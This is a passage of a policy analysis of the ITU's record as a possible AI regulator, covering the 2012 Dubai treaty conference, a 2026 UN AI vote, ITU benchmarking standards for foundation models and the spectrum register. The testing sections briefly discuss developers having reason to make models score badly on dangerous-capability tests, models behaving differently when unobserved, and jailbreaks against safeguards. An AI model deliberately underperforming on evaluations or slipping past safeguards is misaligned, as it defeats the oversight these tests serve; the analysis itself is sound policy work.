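Almost 1,600 delegates from 151 member states attended the Dubai conference, and governments submitted 1,275 proposals, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Many proposals came from regional blocs that had settled a common position beforehand. In the ITU's (2012) compilation for delegates, the Asia-Pacific, Arab, post-Soviet and European groups all proposed to keep the treaty's title, but they agreed on much less in the rest of the text.

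The boldest proposal came from a group that included Russia, China and the United Arab Emirates. Their draft would have given all states equal rights to manage internet names and addresses, encroaching on ICANN's work. Western delegations rejected it, and the sponsors withdrew it within days. On numbers, the final treaty only commits states to try to prevent the misuse of telephone numbers and caller identification.

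Network security and spam took longer because supporters of new rules could point to real problems. But a spam filter has to examine a message to judge whether it is spam. Sharma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that Arab states and Iran backed the text on spam, while some governments saw it as a route to censorship. Delegates softened both articles until states promised only to "endeavour" to secure their networks and limit bulk messages.

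To reassure the doubters, negotiators also added a sentence to the treaty's first article: "These Regulations do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications." That sentence would now get in the way of a rule on AI models. A government could reasonably argue that model weights and a hosted model's answers are both content, in which case the 2012 ITRs would exclude what a distribution rule has to cover.

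Payment divided the conference along different lines. ETNO, an association of European telephone companies, wanted the sender of internet traffic to pay the network that delivered it, as with phone calls. A video site, for example, would have paid for the delivery of its videos. Some developing countries saw a chance to replace their lost income from phone calls. American internet companies would have paid much of the bill, and the proposal failed. Scoop's *Disaster averted, but still a lot not to like* counted its defeat among the conference's better results. Members turned a set of related payment provisions into a resolution asking an ITU study group to look into the matter.

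Delegates also disagreed about which companies the treaty should cover. Some wanted the term "operating agencies", which could have included private networks and perhaps internet companies. Others wanted to cover only companies that governments formally recognise. They settled on "authorized operating agencies", meaning firms that a state authorises or recognises to provide international telecommunication services to the public. AI developers do not fit this definition, so any attempt to regulate them through the ITRs would have to start by renegotiating which companies the treaty covers.

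### The internet resolution and the vote on access

After more than a week of stalemate, the conference chair, Mohamed Al-Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, was promoting a compromise package. *WCIT* (2012), published by EDRi, a European association of digital-rights groups, describes one of the main trades in the package. Delegates would keep the word "internet" out of the treaty and put it in a non-binding resolution. The resolution invited governments to bring internet policy questions to the ITU and repeated the Tunis formula about their equal role.

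Late in the session that began on the evening of 12 December, Al-Ghanim said he wanted a sense of the room on the resolution and then declared it adopted. Reporters Without Borders, in a statement carried by IFEX (2012), pointed out that delegates had not voted. EDRi reports that the move baffled EU delegates, and that it later emerged that ITU chairs commonly test for consensus this way. But many people in the hall already suspected a plan to take over the internet, and a decision made without a vote in the early hours of the morning seemed to confirm it.

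Delegates then argued over the treaty's preamble. They were close to agreeing on a promise to apply the rules in line with their human rights obligations, but some states asked for a second sentence recognising member states' right of access to telecommunication services. Access Now, another digital-rights group, traced the idea to Cuba, which had unsuccessfully proposed an article with similar language against American sanctions. According to the ITU's *Final Transcript* of an earlier session, one delegation argued that access to networks is the human right that falls within the ITU's field.

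Opponents answered that human rights belong to people and that a telecommunication conference should not create new ones for governments. The 1988 treaty already gave any user the right to send traffic, subject to national law. Because the new sentence gave a right to states, its critics saw it as a tool for disputes between governments. Its supporters also had a fair point, since a country under sanctions cannot protect its users' access by itself.

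Iran called for a vote, and EDRi gives the result as 77 for, 33 against and 8 abstentions. The ITU confirms that members voted but gives no tally. By EDRi's count, 118 of roughly 144 delegations took part, and 70 percent of those that chose a side voted yes.

The American delegation then announced that it would not sign. LIRNEasia (2012), an Asian policy research group, recorded the delegation crediting the internet's benefits to 24 years "without UN regulation". The same account lists Egypt and Qatar among a dozen countries that went on to warn that they would be unable to sign. Both signed the next day, so that night's speeches are a poor guide to which countries eventually signed.

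### Who signed

The ITU's *Final Transcript* (2012) of the closing session records that 152 states were represented, of which 144 had valid credentials and could sign. The ITU's list of signatories has 89 names, so 55 eligible states did not sign.

The signatories made up 61.8 percent of the 144, seven signatures short of the two-thirds (96) needed to amend the ITU Constitution. A revision of the ITRs needs only a simple majority, so the Dubai conference produced a valid treaty even though more than half of the union's 193 members at the time had not signed it.

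The 89-to-55 split only partly followed regional blocs and alliances. No member of the European Union signed, while Africa and Latin America were divided. Thirty-eight African delegations signed, but Kenya, Gambia and Malawi, which had the right to sign, did not. Eleven Latin American states signed, including Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, but Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru did not. South Korea and Turkey, both American allies, signed.

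Several of the 55 were undecided. In the closing session, Switzerland and Peru said they needed to consult their capitals. India praised the treaty and four of the five attached resolutions but asked for time because of the fifth, on the internet. The Philippines also wanted to consult at home, and diplomats told Sharma that such hesitation reflected uncertainty over the treaty's benefits. If these four countries had signed along with Kenya, Colombia and Costa Rica, the treaty would have had 96 signatories.

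Tim Maurer and Robert Morgus studied this middle group in *Tipping the Scale* (2014), using the Dubai line-up as a starting point to identify 30 "swing states" that could decide later contests over internet governance. A treaty needs more than the swing states, though. Winning them over would have brought the ITRs past two-thirds, but without the United States, and CircleID (2012) noted that the countries that declined to sign still dominated internet traffic.

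### How dangerous the treaty was

In an EDRi article, a lawyer at the free-expression group Article 19 warned that the vague promise on network security could lend legitimacy to censorship and surveillance. The article noted the US objection that a treaty excluding content should not deal with spam, which nobody can identify without looking at content. Some critics also argued that a state might use the right of access to force internet companies to serve organisations or territories they would rather not serve.

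On the other side, the ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, told the closing session that "there are no treaty provisions on the Internet." Richard Hill, a former member of the ITU's secretariat, has argued in more detail that the text was modest and the alarm exaggerated. Hill knew the negotiations from the inside but also had some reason to defend a former employer. BusinessTech, a business news site, predicted little effect on carriers or consumers in *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* (2012). Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* noted that even the head of the American delegation admitted that the likely harm was much smaller than the possible harm.

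The treaty's text supports the defenders. States already had the power to block traffic that threatened their security, and "endeavour" commits them to little. EDRi itself called the chair's package "just about acceptable" before the access clause was added. The critics had a stronger case about where the rules were heading. Union members had tried during that same fortnight to take over internet names and addresses, and the critics expected the next conference to build on whatever this one accepted. They also lost almost nothing by refusing, because the 1988 rules continued to apply to them.

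Mild wording therefore does not guarantee agreement. Governments that distrust the ITU's ambitions may reject even a vague promise, and those that hold the valuable technology can usually do so without serious consequences.

### Two treaties and three expert groups

The revised ITRs took effect in January 2015, more than eight years after the resolution that began the review. Since then, states that accepted the 2012 text have applied it among themselves, while all others have stayed with the 1988 text. IP-Watch (2012) had explained that the United States, the EU and Japan could keep the old rules. Calls and data still pass between the two groups, which suggests that neither version has much effect on the networks.

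The dispute over ICANN was settled outside the ITU. In 2016 the US government let its contract with ICANN lapse and passed oversight to a community of companies, engineers, users and governments that ICANN convenes. The US was willing to give up control of an important resource, but to a body in which governments do not have the deciding votes.

ITU members set up three expert groups on the ITRs, starting in 2017, 2019 and 2023, but none agreed on whether to revise the treaty. The last group held its final meeting on 19 January 2026. *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026), published by the RCC, the regional organisation of post-Soviet communications ministries, lists contributions from Belarus, Tajikistan, the Russian companies MegaFon and Rostelecom, and the RCC itself. The United States had proposed changes to the draft report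 in August 2025, according to the ITU's *Contribution by the United States* (2025).

The group's final report gave members three options: suspend the talks until a consensus emerged, reconvene the group to look for one, or call a new WCIT to revise or even annul the provisions. After nine years, the experts could not recommend one of them. The report went to the Council in the spring, and the decision went to the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha.

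Two days before the conference opened, African states submitted an amendment to Resolution 146 on how the ITU reviews the treaty, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the multistakeholder model, already opposed a new WCIT. Its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warned that another conference could revive the 2012 split and open the way to treaty rules on the internet. The Internet Society also still opposes sender-pays schemes, so the payment idea defeated in Dubai has not gone away.

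The Doha conference's decision on Resolution 146 is not yet public. Even if it made the choice most favourable to a new treaty, the process would end in 2035 at the pace of the last revision, while open models now match restricted ones within about three to ten months.

### The November 2026 vote on AI

Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI in the Assembly's 2026 debate, up from five delegations four years earlier. In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic questions, voted on an AI governance draft introduced by Russia and co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. This vote helps to show whether the 2012 blocs still exist.

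EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises the UN's press release, reports 79 votes for, 57 against and 47 abstentions. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. The higher figure is more likely to be correct, since it brings the total to 183, the same turnout as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms.

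The resolution's text was mild. It affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI, supported the existing scientific panel and global dialogue, and called for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Aleshin (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, reported for Russian state media that Russia's deputy ambassador presented the resolution as a stand against the dominance of a few countries and corporations.

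The draft's opponents mostly objected to the procedure. Ireland, for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before that process had held substantive discussions. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. As in Dubai, a weak text divided delegations because of who had written it and how it was introduced.

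| Countries | Dubai, 2012 | UN committee, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, China, Egypt, Iran, Mexico, Qatar | Signed | For |
| Russia, Burkina Faso | Signed | Sponsored the draft |
| India | Did not sign | For |
| Belarus | Did not sign | Sponsored the draft |
| Paraguay | Signed | Against |
| Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, United States | Did not sign | Against |

The votes for Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar come from Govorit Moskva's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту*; EconoTimes reported the others. Voting for a recommendation commits a state to much less than signing a treaty does. Even so, the core of each camp looks similar in both cases, and the opposing camps are almost the same size, at 55 and 57.

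Fewer states backed the Russian draft (79) than signed in Dubai (89), although about 40 more took part. India, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua backed the draft but had not signed in 2012, so at most 75 of its supporters were signatories, and at least 14 of the 89 signatories voted no, abstained or stayed away. Some of the 47 abstainers probably wanted something more practical than another statement. Zambia, for example, abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next global dialogue.

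Countries have lined up differently on other AI decisions. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led AI resolution without a vote, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Only the United States and Paraguay opposed the scientific panel when the Assembly approved it in February 2026. The United States and Russia both voted no on a text about military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Countries' positions depend at least as much on the subject as on their bloc, so the 2012 camps would not automatically carry over to a treaty on models.

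### What the line-up predicts for AI models

In 2012 the United States argued that the internet had done well without top-down government control, but in 2026 it used export controls to cut off foreigners from two American models. China wanted a stronger role for states in 2012. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October 2026 China called for more open-source cooperation with developing countries. Chinese companies publish the most capable open weights.

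The reversal is smaller than it looks. The United States has consistently opposed international authority over American technology; it told the UN that the military AI text risked "centralized control over a critical technology". China's support for open weights is also consistent with its signing the treaty in Dubai, since both appeal to countries that resent depending on American suppliers. But the practical effect of each position has changed. The United States is now withholding technology, so it can no longer appeal to openness when it refuses a treaty.

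If a bloc proposed that states have a right of access to frontier models, its members would repeat Cuba's old complaint about sanctions almost word for word, this time against export controls. Most of the 79, including India and Brazil, would have reason to support the proposal. The United States would refuse, since such a right would have made the June controls a breach. Europe's position is harder to predict. It sided with Washington in both votes, but European users lost access in June like everyone else outside the United States, and some of their governments might abstain.

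Such a proposal could easily pass and still achieve nothing, because the right would be unenforceable against the developers it was meant for unless the United States signed. If the November vote were repeated at an ITU conference with 183 delegations, 79 votes to 57 would be enough to revise the ITRs. Changing the Convention would take 92 votes, so 13 of the 47 abstainers would also have to vote in favor. Changing the Constitution would take 122 votes, which would require 43 of the abstainers.

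A duty to withhold dangerous model weights would break up the 2012 blocs. China would probably resist because the rule would fall hardest on its own companies, and many of its allies in the November vote would resist because they depend on free models. The United States might like the effect on Chinese competitors, but it has so far left open models out of its own framework, and American firms lobby against restrictions. With so little support, a chair looking for consensus would most likely drop the idea before a vote.

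Testing before release divides countries differently again, separating those with the leading developers from the governments asking for protection from the models. Mills writes that Finland and Norway led the September declaration in favour of mandatory tests, which the United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign. The 2012 dispute had no real equivalent to this division, because the internet's critics and defenders were both spread over dozens of countries.

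The analogy with Dubai is weakest on what happens after negotiations fail. The 55 states that stayed out still shared the 1988 treaty with the 89 that signed, and their networks stayed connected because international calls need a network at both ends. Frontier models have no older treaty to fall back on. Countries would also depend on each other less, since a country that has downloaded a model's weights can run it without anyone's cooperation. A split over models would leave each government with its own export rules and hosting laws, much as in 2026, and with less reason to resume negotiations than the telephone companies had.

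## Writing the tests a model must pass: the ITU's standards record

Any rule on distribution would need a test for which models require permission. Writing technical standards is the ITU's most routine work, and it has more than 6,000 voluntary Recommendations in force. The governments that split over a treaty in Dubai have kept drafting standards together since.

### How members make a Recommendation

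The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly meets every four years and sets the topics, according to the ITU (2022). Study groups, which are standing committees of experts from governments, companies and universities, then develop the standards. A draft starts only when a member submits a written proposal, called a contribution, so a subject that no member writes about gets no standard. A group that takes up a proposal appoints editors, asks for more contributions and revises the text until nobody sustains an objection. The ITU's staff organise the meetings and publish the results but do not write the standards. The members include states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and organisations, according to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*.

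Most finished drafts go through a fast procedure called the Alternative Approval Process. Once the study group judges the text mature, it gives its "consent", and the secretariat posts the draft online for four weeks. If nobody sends more than editorial corrections, the text becomes a Recommendation. Otherwise the experts revise it and post it for three more weeks, or take it back to the next meeting. ITU's *Standards approval* puts the average length of the whole process at two months. Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process* records that until 1988 members approved standards only at the end of each four-year cycle.

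Drafts with regulatory implications go through the Traditional Approval Process, in which the ITU formally consults governments. At least 70 percent of those that reply must support considering the text, and no member state present at the deciding meeting may oppose it. Most of the texts on the ITU's list of recent approvals were approved four to eight months after the consultation circular, and a few took more than a year. According to ITU's *About AAP*, a study group can also move a draft from the fast procedure to the slow one.

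A test that decides whether a company may release a model has regulatory implications, so it would go through the ITU's slower approval process. A single government, such as the United States or China, could then block the draft, at least until the next assembly, held every four years, where members could vote on it.

### Nine months against two

The ITU's main AI test so far is Recommendation F.748.44, on benchmarking foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks). ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) dates the start of the work to 19 June 2024. According to the ITU's approval record, the study group consented to the text on 24 January 2025 and the ITU approved it on 16 March. Drafting took 219 days and approval 51, about nine months in total. Under the slow procedure, where approval takes four to eight months, the same text would have taken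 11 to 15 months.

Model releases come much faster. OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. These releases were about two months apart on average, not counting those of other developers. At that rate, four leading models would appear while members wrote and approved a test on the fast route, and five to seven on the slow route. By then an open-weight model would probably have caught up with the model that prompted the test.

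The delay is less serious if the Recommendation fixes only the method and a smaller body keeps the questions and pass marks up to date. The ITU already does something similar with its fortnightly Operational Bulletin, which carries changes that networks need to stay connected, so operators need not wait for a new standard each time. But changing a pass mark for AI models is a much bigger decision than updating a telephone code, and governments would probably fight over who sat on the smaller body.

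### Which standards the world took up

H.264 is a format for compressing video. In 2001 the ITU's video experts began working on it with the Moving Picture Experts Group, which works under ISO and IEC, and in 2003 the organisations published the same text under their own numbers. H.264 needed roughly half as much data as the format used on DVDs for the same picture quality, and makers of televisions, phones, Blu-ray players and web browsers adopted it. The standard defines exactly how a decoder must rebuild the picture and lets companies compete on how they compress the video. It comes with test files, which a manufacturer runs through a decoder to compare the output with the correct pictures. Any difference counts as a failure.

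Even H.264 met opposition because companies that owned patents on it charged royalties. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, resisted it for years. H.264's successor, H.265, had several competing groups of patent holders and spread more slowly. Google, Netflix, Amazon and others then developed a royalty-free format, AV1, outside the ITU.

X.509 certificates reached even more people, because every secure website now uses one. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular name. The ITU's standards committee published the format in 1988 as part of X.500, a plan for a worldwide electronic directory that never came about. In the mid-1990s the browser company Netscape used the certificates to secure web connections, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open association of engineers, wrote a narrower version for the internet.

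The ITU supplied the format for certificates, but browser makers decide which companies they trust to issue them. In 2011, after an intruder issued false certificates through the Dutch company DigiNotar, browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, and it was bankrupt within weeks. The power to punish a bad issuer lay with a few software companies that users already depended on.

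The Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) protocols had far more official support. From the late 1970s, ISO and the ITU's committee designed a complete set of rules that would let computers from any manufacturer communicate. Governments backed them, and from 1990 the United States required federal agencies to ask for OSI when they bought network equipment. But TCP/IP, which researchers had developed with American military funding, already worked and came free with a popular version of the Unix operating system. OSI products arrived late and cost more. The US government dropped the requirement in 1995, and the internet runs on TCP/IP.

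China's "New IP" proposal did not become a standard. In September 2019 Huawei, Chinese state-owned carriers and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to start work on a new network design, arguing that existing protocols could not support future uses such as holographic calls. The IETF answered that engineers could extend the existing protocols. Western governments and campaigners feared a network in which operators had more control over each user's traffic. By the end of 2020 the study groups had declined to take up the proposal for lack of consensus. Other proposals failed at the 2024 standards assembly. The DNS Research Federation, a British non-profit, lists among them an attempt to have members declare that the move to IPv6, the internet's newer addressing system, is inherently insecure.

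Around 2019, ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies wrote many of the ITU's drafts on facial recognition and video surveillance. There were few competing contributions, and members approved several of the resulting standards. Human-rights advocates complained that engineers were settling questions about policing and privacy in meetings that campaigners rarely attended. The standards may have had some influence, because governments without their own experts often borrow the ITU's texts. But buyers who wanted to know which product worked best relied on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies send their software to NIST, which tests it on images the companies have never seen and publishes the scores. Chinese companies also took part, and some ranked near the top.

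H.264 and X.509 spread because a company that ignored them would immediately have had phones that could not play other people's videos, or a website that browsers warned users against visiting. OSI also promised compatibility, but TCP/IP already provided it. The ITU says its voluntary standards are widely used because they are high-quality and keep networks connected.

Safety tests offer developers no such incentive, since a model answers questions just as well without being tested. Developers would need another reason to submit their models, such as a law or a demand from a large customer or insurer. Mandates are not always enough, as OSI showed, though a legal bar on unapproved models would be harder for buyers to escape than a rule about government purchasing.

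### What the AI standards measure

In a paper for a UN commission in November 2025, the ITU (2025) counted "over 470 AI standards" published or in development. The Secretary-General's report to the Council the following March gave the same figure but applied it to standards "and related publications", so the total includes drafts and documents that are not standards. More than 150 of the ITU's AI-related Recommendations come from Study Group 21, which covers multimedia. Titles in AI Standards Hub's *ITU-T F.748.38 (06/2024)* include cloud platforms for labelling data and systems that monitor drivers' behaviour. Others on the ITU's approval lists cover power grid maintenance and robots that inspect tunnels. Most of this is useful industrial work that has nothing to do with who may have a frontier model.

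F.748.44 is more relevant to the question. Its table of contents lists the abilities to test, the test questions, the method, the testing software and an appendix of use cases. According to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, the questions include multiple-choice and subjective ones of varying difficulty. Software typically compares the answers with a key in automated evaluation, while people judge them in manual evaluation.

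The standard lists six abilities. The middle column below gives the usual meaning of each heading in AI benchmarking, and the last column gives a related question a regulator would have to ask.

| Ability in F.748.44 | What testers usually look for | What a regulator would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Correct answers about a given text | Can it interpret laboratory instructions for a dangerous pathogen? |
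| Generation | Good summaries, essays or code | Can it write code that breaks into a real system? |
| Reasoning | Solutions to problems with several steps | Can it plan and carry out a long attack? |
| Knowledge | Accurate facts from many fields | Does it know things about weapons that are hard to find? |
| Reliability | Consistently correct answers | Does it behave the same way when it appears that nobody is checking? |
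| Robustness | Stable answers despite typos or odd wording | Do its safeguards hold against people trying to break them? |

None of the standard's headings covers dangerous capabilities, because its purpose, according to the ITU's summary, is to make comparisons between models consistent and to help users choose products. Buyers want a high score, but a high score on the questions in the last column would be a reason to hold a model back. A developer seeking permission to release a model therefore has a reason to let it do badly, whereas one competing for customers will try to do well.

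A companion standard, F.748.77, comes somewhat closer. Members approved it in December 2025, 58 days after the study group's consent. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* lists the standard's criteria as functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and real-world applicability. They include how well a model withstands adversarial inputs (inputs designed to make it fail, such as jailbreaks). The testing tools should disclose their metrics and give consistent results, but publishing those results is optional and would have to become mandatory if a regulator used the standard.

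The rest of the series has less to do with safety. One draft measures how many tokens (words or fragments of words) a service produces per second and how long users wait for the first one. Another standard scores multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, partly with BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's text matches a human reference.

### The testing system under Chinese leadership

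The study group's members are now turning F.748.44 into a working system. Stokel-Walker reports that its backers call it global public infrastructure for AI evaluation, and that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, leads the work. At the July 2026 summit in Geneva they launched an international initiative to develop it jointly. Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026) reports that the organisers of a workshop there on evaluating models called it an "open, exploratory discussion".

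A working test system would be an advance on a written standard, as NIST's work on facial recognition showed, and could also help countries that cannot test models themselves. But the quality of a test depends on who sets the questions, who sees them in advance and who marks the answers, and an agreed method leaves those choices to the operator.

China has not relied on the ITU's test for its own safety work. In July, a few days after the summit, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities had begun building a state-led safety benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and false answers. China also has its own national standard for testing large models, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025). It came out on 28 February 2025, sixteen days before members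 approved F.748.44, and both documents have headings for understanding and generation. The similarity could come from shared authors or from common usage in the field.

### Could these tests decide a release?

The dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak is a good test of these standards. F.748.44 would have produced scores for the model's reasoning and general knowledge, which neither side disputed. A test of adversarial robustness under F.748.77 might have shown how often the jailbreak worked. To settle whether the jailbreak gave users anything that other public models did not, a tester would have needed to give several models the same software, with and without the jailbreak, and compare what the models found.

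National institutes and developers run tests much more like this. They test what a model can do in areas such as hacking and biology, often with its safeguards switched off, and separately attack the safeguards, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and others did before Fable 5's launch. They also try different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts to find the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. An evaluator who skips this step may mistake a poorly prompted model for a safe one. AISI describes guidance from the institutes' international network on how to improve elicitation from one round to the next, which logs to keep and how to find errors in a test.

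The network dates from November 2024. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of them have run tests together. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. China belongs to the ITU but not to the network, which is the best reason to involve the ITU in testing.

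Still, writing an international pass mark would be much harder than writing H.264's test files. A decoder either reproduces the picture or fails to, but a model may solve a task on one attempt and miss it on the next. Suppose a rule barred any model that solves more than 10 of 50 hacking tasks, and a model has an independent one-in-five chance on each. It would solve 10 on average, and chance would let it pass about 58 percent of the time. If the developer could run the test three times and submit the lowest score, the model would pass about 93 percent of the time. A usable standard would have to fix the number of attempts, the tools, the spending on each task and how to treat scores near the limit. Engineers can agree on those details, but how much risk justifies withholding a model is a political judgment, and Washington and Anthropic disagreed on it even though both were American.

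The need for secrecy is another difficulty. Anyone can read a Recommendation, so developers could prepare for a test published in one, and some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish. The ITU could publish the method and keep the test material private, as NIST does, but its members would have to trust whoever held the material. Governments that classify their own tests, as the United States does, are unlikely to share them with an organisation of 194 member states.

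The ITU's 2025 report *AI Standards for Global Impact* records that a discussion on trustworthy AI testing at an ITU meeting found existing ways of sharing information inadequate and urged organisations to avoid duplicating one another's work. Participants at the summits of summer 2026 generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the national institutes, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The ITU would be well suited to setting a standard for how such evaluators report their results. The standard could require details such as the model version, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on, without any government having to reveal its test questions.

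### Identifying AI agents

The focus group on AI agents, launched on 9 July 2026, is at an earlier stage. Constantin explains that a focus group gathers experts before members start on a formal standard. According to IT Edge News' *AI beckons to everyone everywhere*, this one aims to develop frameworks for trusted digital identity that cover an agent's whole lifecycle. Its backers include Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments.

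Identity for AI agents is a promising subject for the ITU, because its security group, Study Group 17, maintains the X.509 certificate standard and is already drafting work in this area. An agent could carry a certificate naming the company responsible for it, and a bank could turn away agents without one. If the certificate also named the underlying model, the bank could refuse agents running on a model its government has not approved. Developers would have a commercial reason to comply, as websites did with X.509, since an agent that no bank or shop will deal with is of limited use.

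Even so, the certificate would control what an agent can do in other people's systems, but not the distribution of its model. Somebody who has downloaded open weights can use them privately without a certificate, or use them to write attack code that a person then runs. The bank would also need to know that the certificate described the model accurately, which is hard to establish when the agent runs on its owner's computer.

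### Standards where treaties fail

Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau, argued at the July summit that international standards are the most practical way to start cooperating on AI governance, "a domain where consensus has proven elusive". Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, added that standards give companies credibility and access to markets. Past experience supports their argument. American and Chinese companies both use the ITU's H.264 and X.509 standards, even though the US government refused the 2012 treaty. Experts can also agree on how to measure something while their governments disagree about what to do with the result.

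International standards can also gain legal force indirectly. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. A country might therefore find a law on testing AI products easier to defend if the law used the ITU's method. However, the agreement covers goods, and lawyers could dispute whether a hosted model is one. The agreement also lets governments depart from a standard for national security, the reason the United States gave for its controls on Anthropic.

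The argument is weaker on the step from measuring models to permitting their distribution. Members approved F.748.44 quickly, under the procedure for texts without regulatory implications, and it is not binding. Once a score could keep a product off the market, governments would have good reason to move the next version to the slow procedure and contest its thresholds, much as they contested New IP.

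A standard could still have practical effects in countries that chose to use it. A government with no testing institute could require suppliers to report F.748.77 results before its ministries buy a chatbot, and if enough governments did so, developers would run the tests routinely. Officials would then know more about the models they were buying. But the government would have no control over a model that its citizens download from a foreign website, and the developer would have no reason to test that model for dangerous capabilities unless another authority asked.

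## Keeping a register of rights: what spectrum and orbit coordination shows

Unlike the ITU's standards, which are voluntary, its Radio Regulations are a binding treaty. Under them, states file claims to frequencies and satellite orbits, settle conflicts with one another, and have the results entered in a register in Geneva. A regulator of frontier models would also need a register, and this is the ITU's closest experience. The system is good at preventing accidental interference between signals but much worse at stopping states from claiming far more than they will use.

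### From a band of frequencies to an entry in the register

The procedure starts with a table at the core of the treaty, which governments can revise at a World Radiocommunication Conference about every four years. The table splits the radio spectrum from 8.3 kilohertz to 3,000 gigahertz into bands and allocates each band to one or more of over forty services, such as broadcasting or satellite links, according to the ITU's guide to its space rules. A secondary service may share a band with primary ones, but it must not interfere with them and cannot claim protection from interference by them. Each state licenses its own users within these allocations, and the table itself does not assign frequencies to companies.

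A satellite needs more than a national licence because its signal can reach many countries. A company cannot apply to the ITU directly, so its government files on its behalf, giving details such as the orbit and the frequencies. *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination* (Karina, 2024) sets out the timetable for systems whose governments have to reach agreement with other governments. The ITU's staff take four months to check the filing against the table of frequency allocations, identify the states it may affect, and publish it.

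Other states then have four months to comment. An objector must send the technical data behind its objection and suggest a solution. When the filing is for a constellation (a group of satellites that work together), a state that does not reply in time generally counts as unaffected.

The next step is negotiation, which the ITU calls coordination. Priority is first come, first served, so a later filer has to seek the agreement of earlier ones, though the earlier ones must also try to make room. The two sides have to negotiate but are not required to reach an agreement. They might agree to lower the power of a beam, move a satellite slightly, or split the frequencies.

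The state then notifies the ITU of the final details, and the staff check them again. If the filing passes, it goes into the Master International Frequency Register. A state that has failed to reach agreement can still get an entry if it shows that it tried and promises to eliminate any harmful interference that results. An entry that conforms to the rules carries a right to international recognition. According to the ITU, this means other states must take the entry into account when they assign their own frequencies. A state can also record a use that breaks the rules, but only for information and without gaining this right.

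The filing lapses unless the state brings the system into use within seven years. In geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite appears fixed in the sky, this means keeping a working satellite at the stated position for 90 days in a row.

A single satellite used to be enough to secure a place in the register for a constellation of thousands. In 2019 members added deployment milestones for certain bands and services. According to ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, a state must deploy 10 percent of the constellation within two years after the seven-year period ends, 50 percent within five years and all of it within seven, or nine, twelve and fourteen years after the filing. A state that misses a milestone keeps its entry but must reduce it to ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the first milestone, twice the number at the second, and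 the actual number at the third.

The ITU's list of these systems in April 2025 shows why members wanted milestones. A French filing for 5,538 satellites had met its seven-year deadline with one satellite in orbit, and it needed 554 by that August to keep the whole entry. Norway's STEAM-1, filed for the American company SpaceX, was listed with 442 of its 4,408 satellites deployed, one more than the tenth it needed. SpaceX had thousands of satellites in orbit by then, so the list probably shows what Norway reported at the milestone. The register therefore depends on what states report, and those reports can be years old.

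### Why states comply

*"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space* (Galeriu, 2018) explains that two transmissions on the same frequency in the same area degrade each other and may destroy both signals. Operators therefore have a reason to respect the register even if no one enforces it.

Suppose operator A has registered a channel, and operator B can either use the same channel or move to another that is slightly less convenient. If B uses A's channel, the signals collide and both earn nothing. If B moves, A earns 10 and B earns 8. B will move, because breaking the first-come rule would cost it 8. Both operators would still prefer the better channel, and the rule settles in advance who gets it.

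Breaches are also easy to notice. An operator whose customers lose their signal knows within minutes, and monitoring stations can often locate the source of an unwanted transmission. In its guide, the ITU asks states to monitor other countries' transmissions as well as their own. This does not restrain a government that jams a signal on purpose, and the ITU receives complaints about such jamming.

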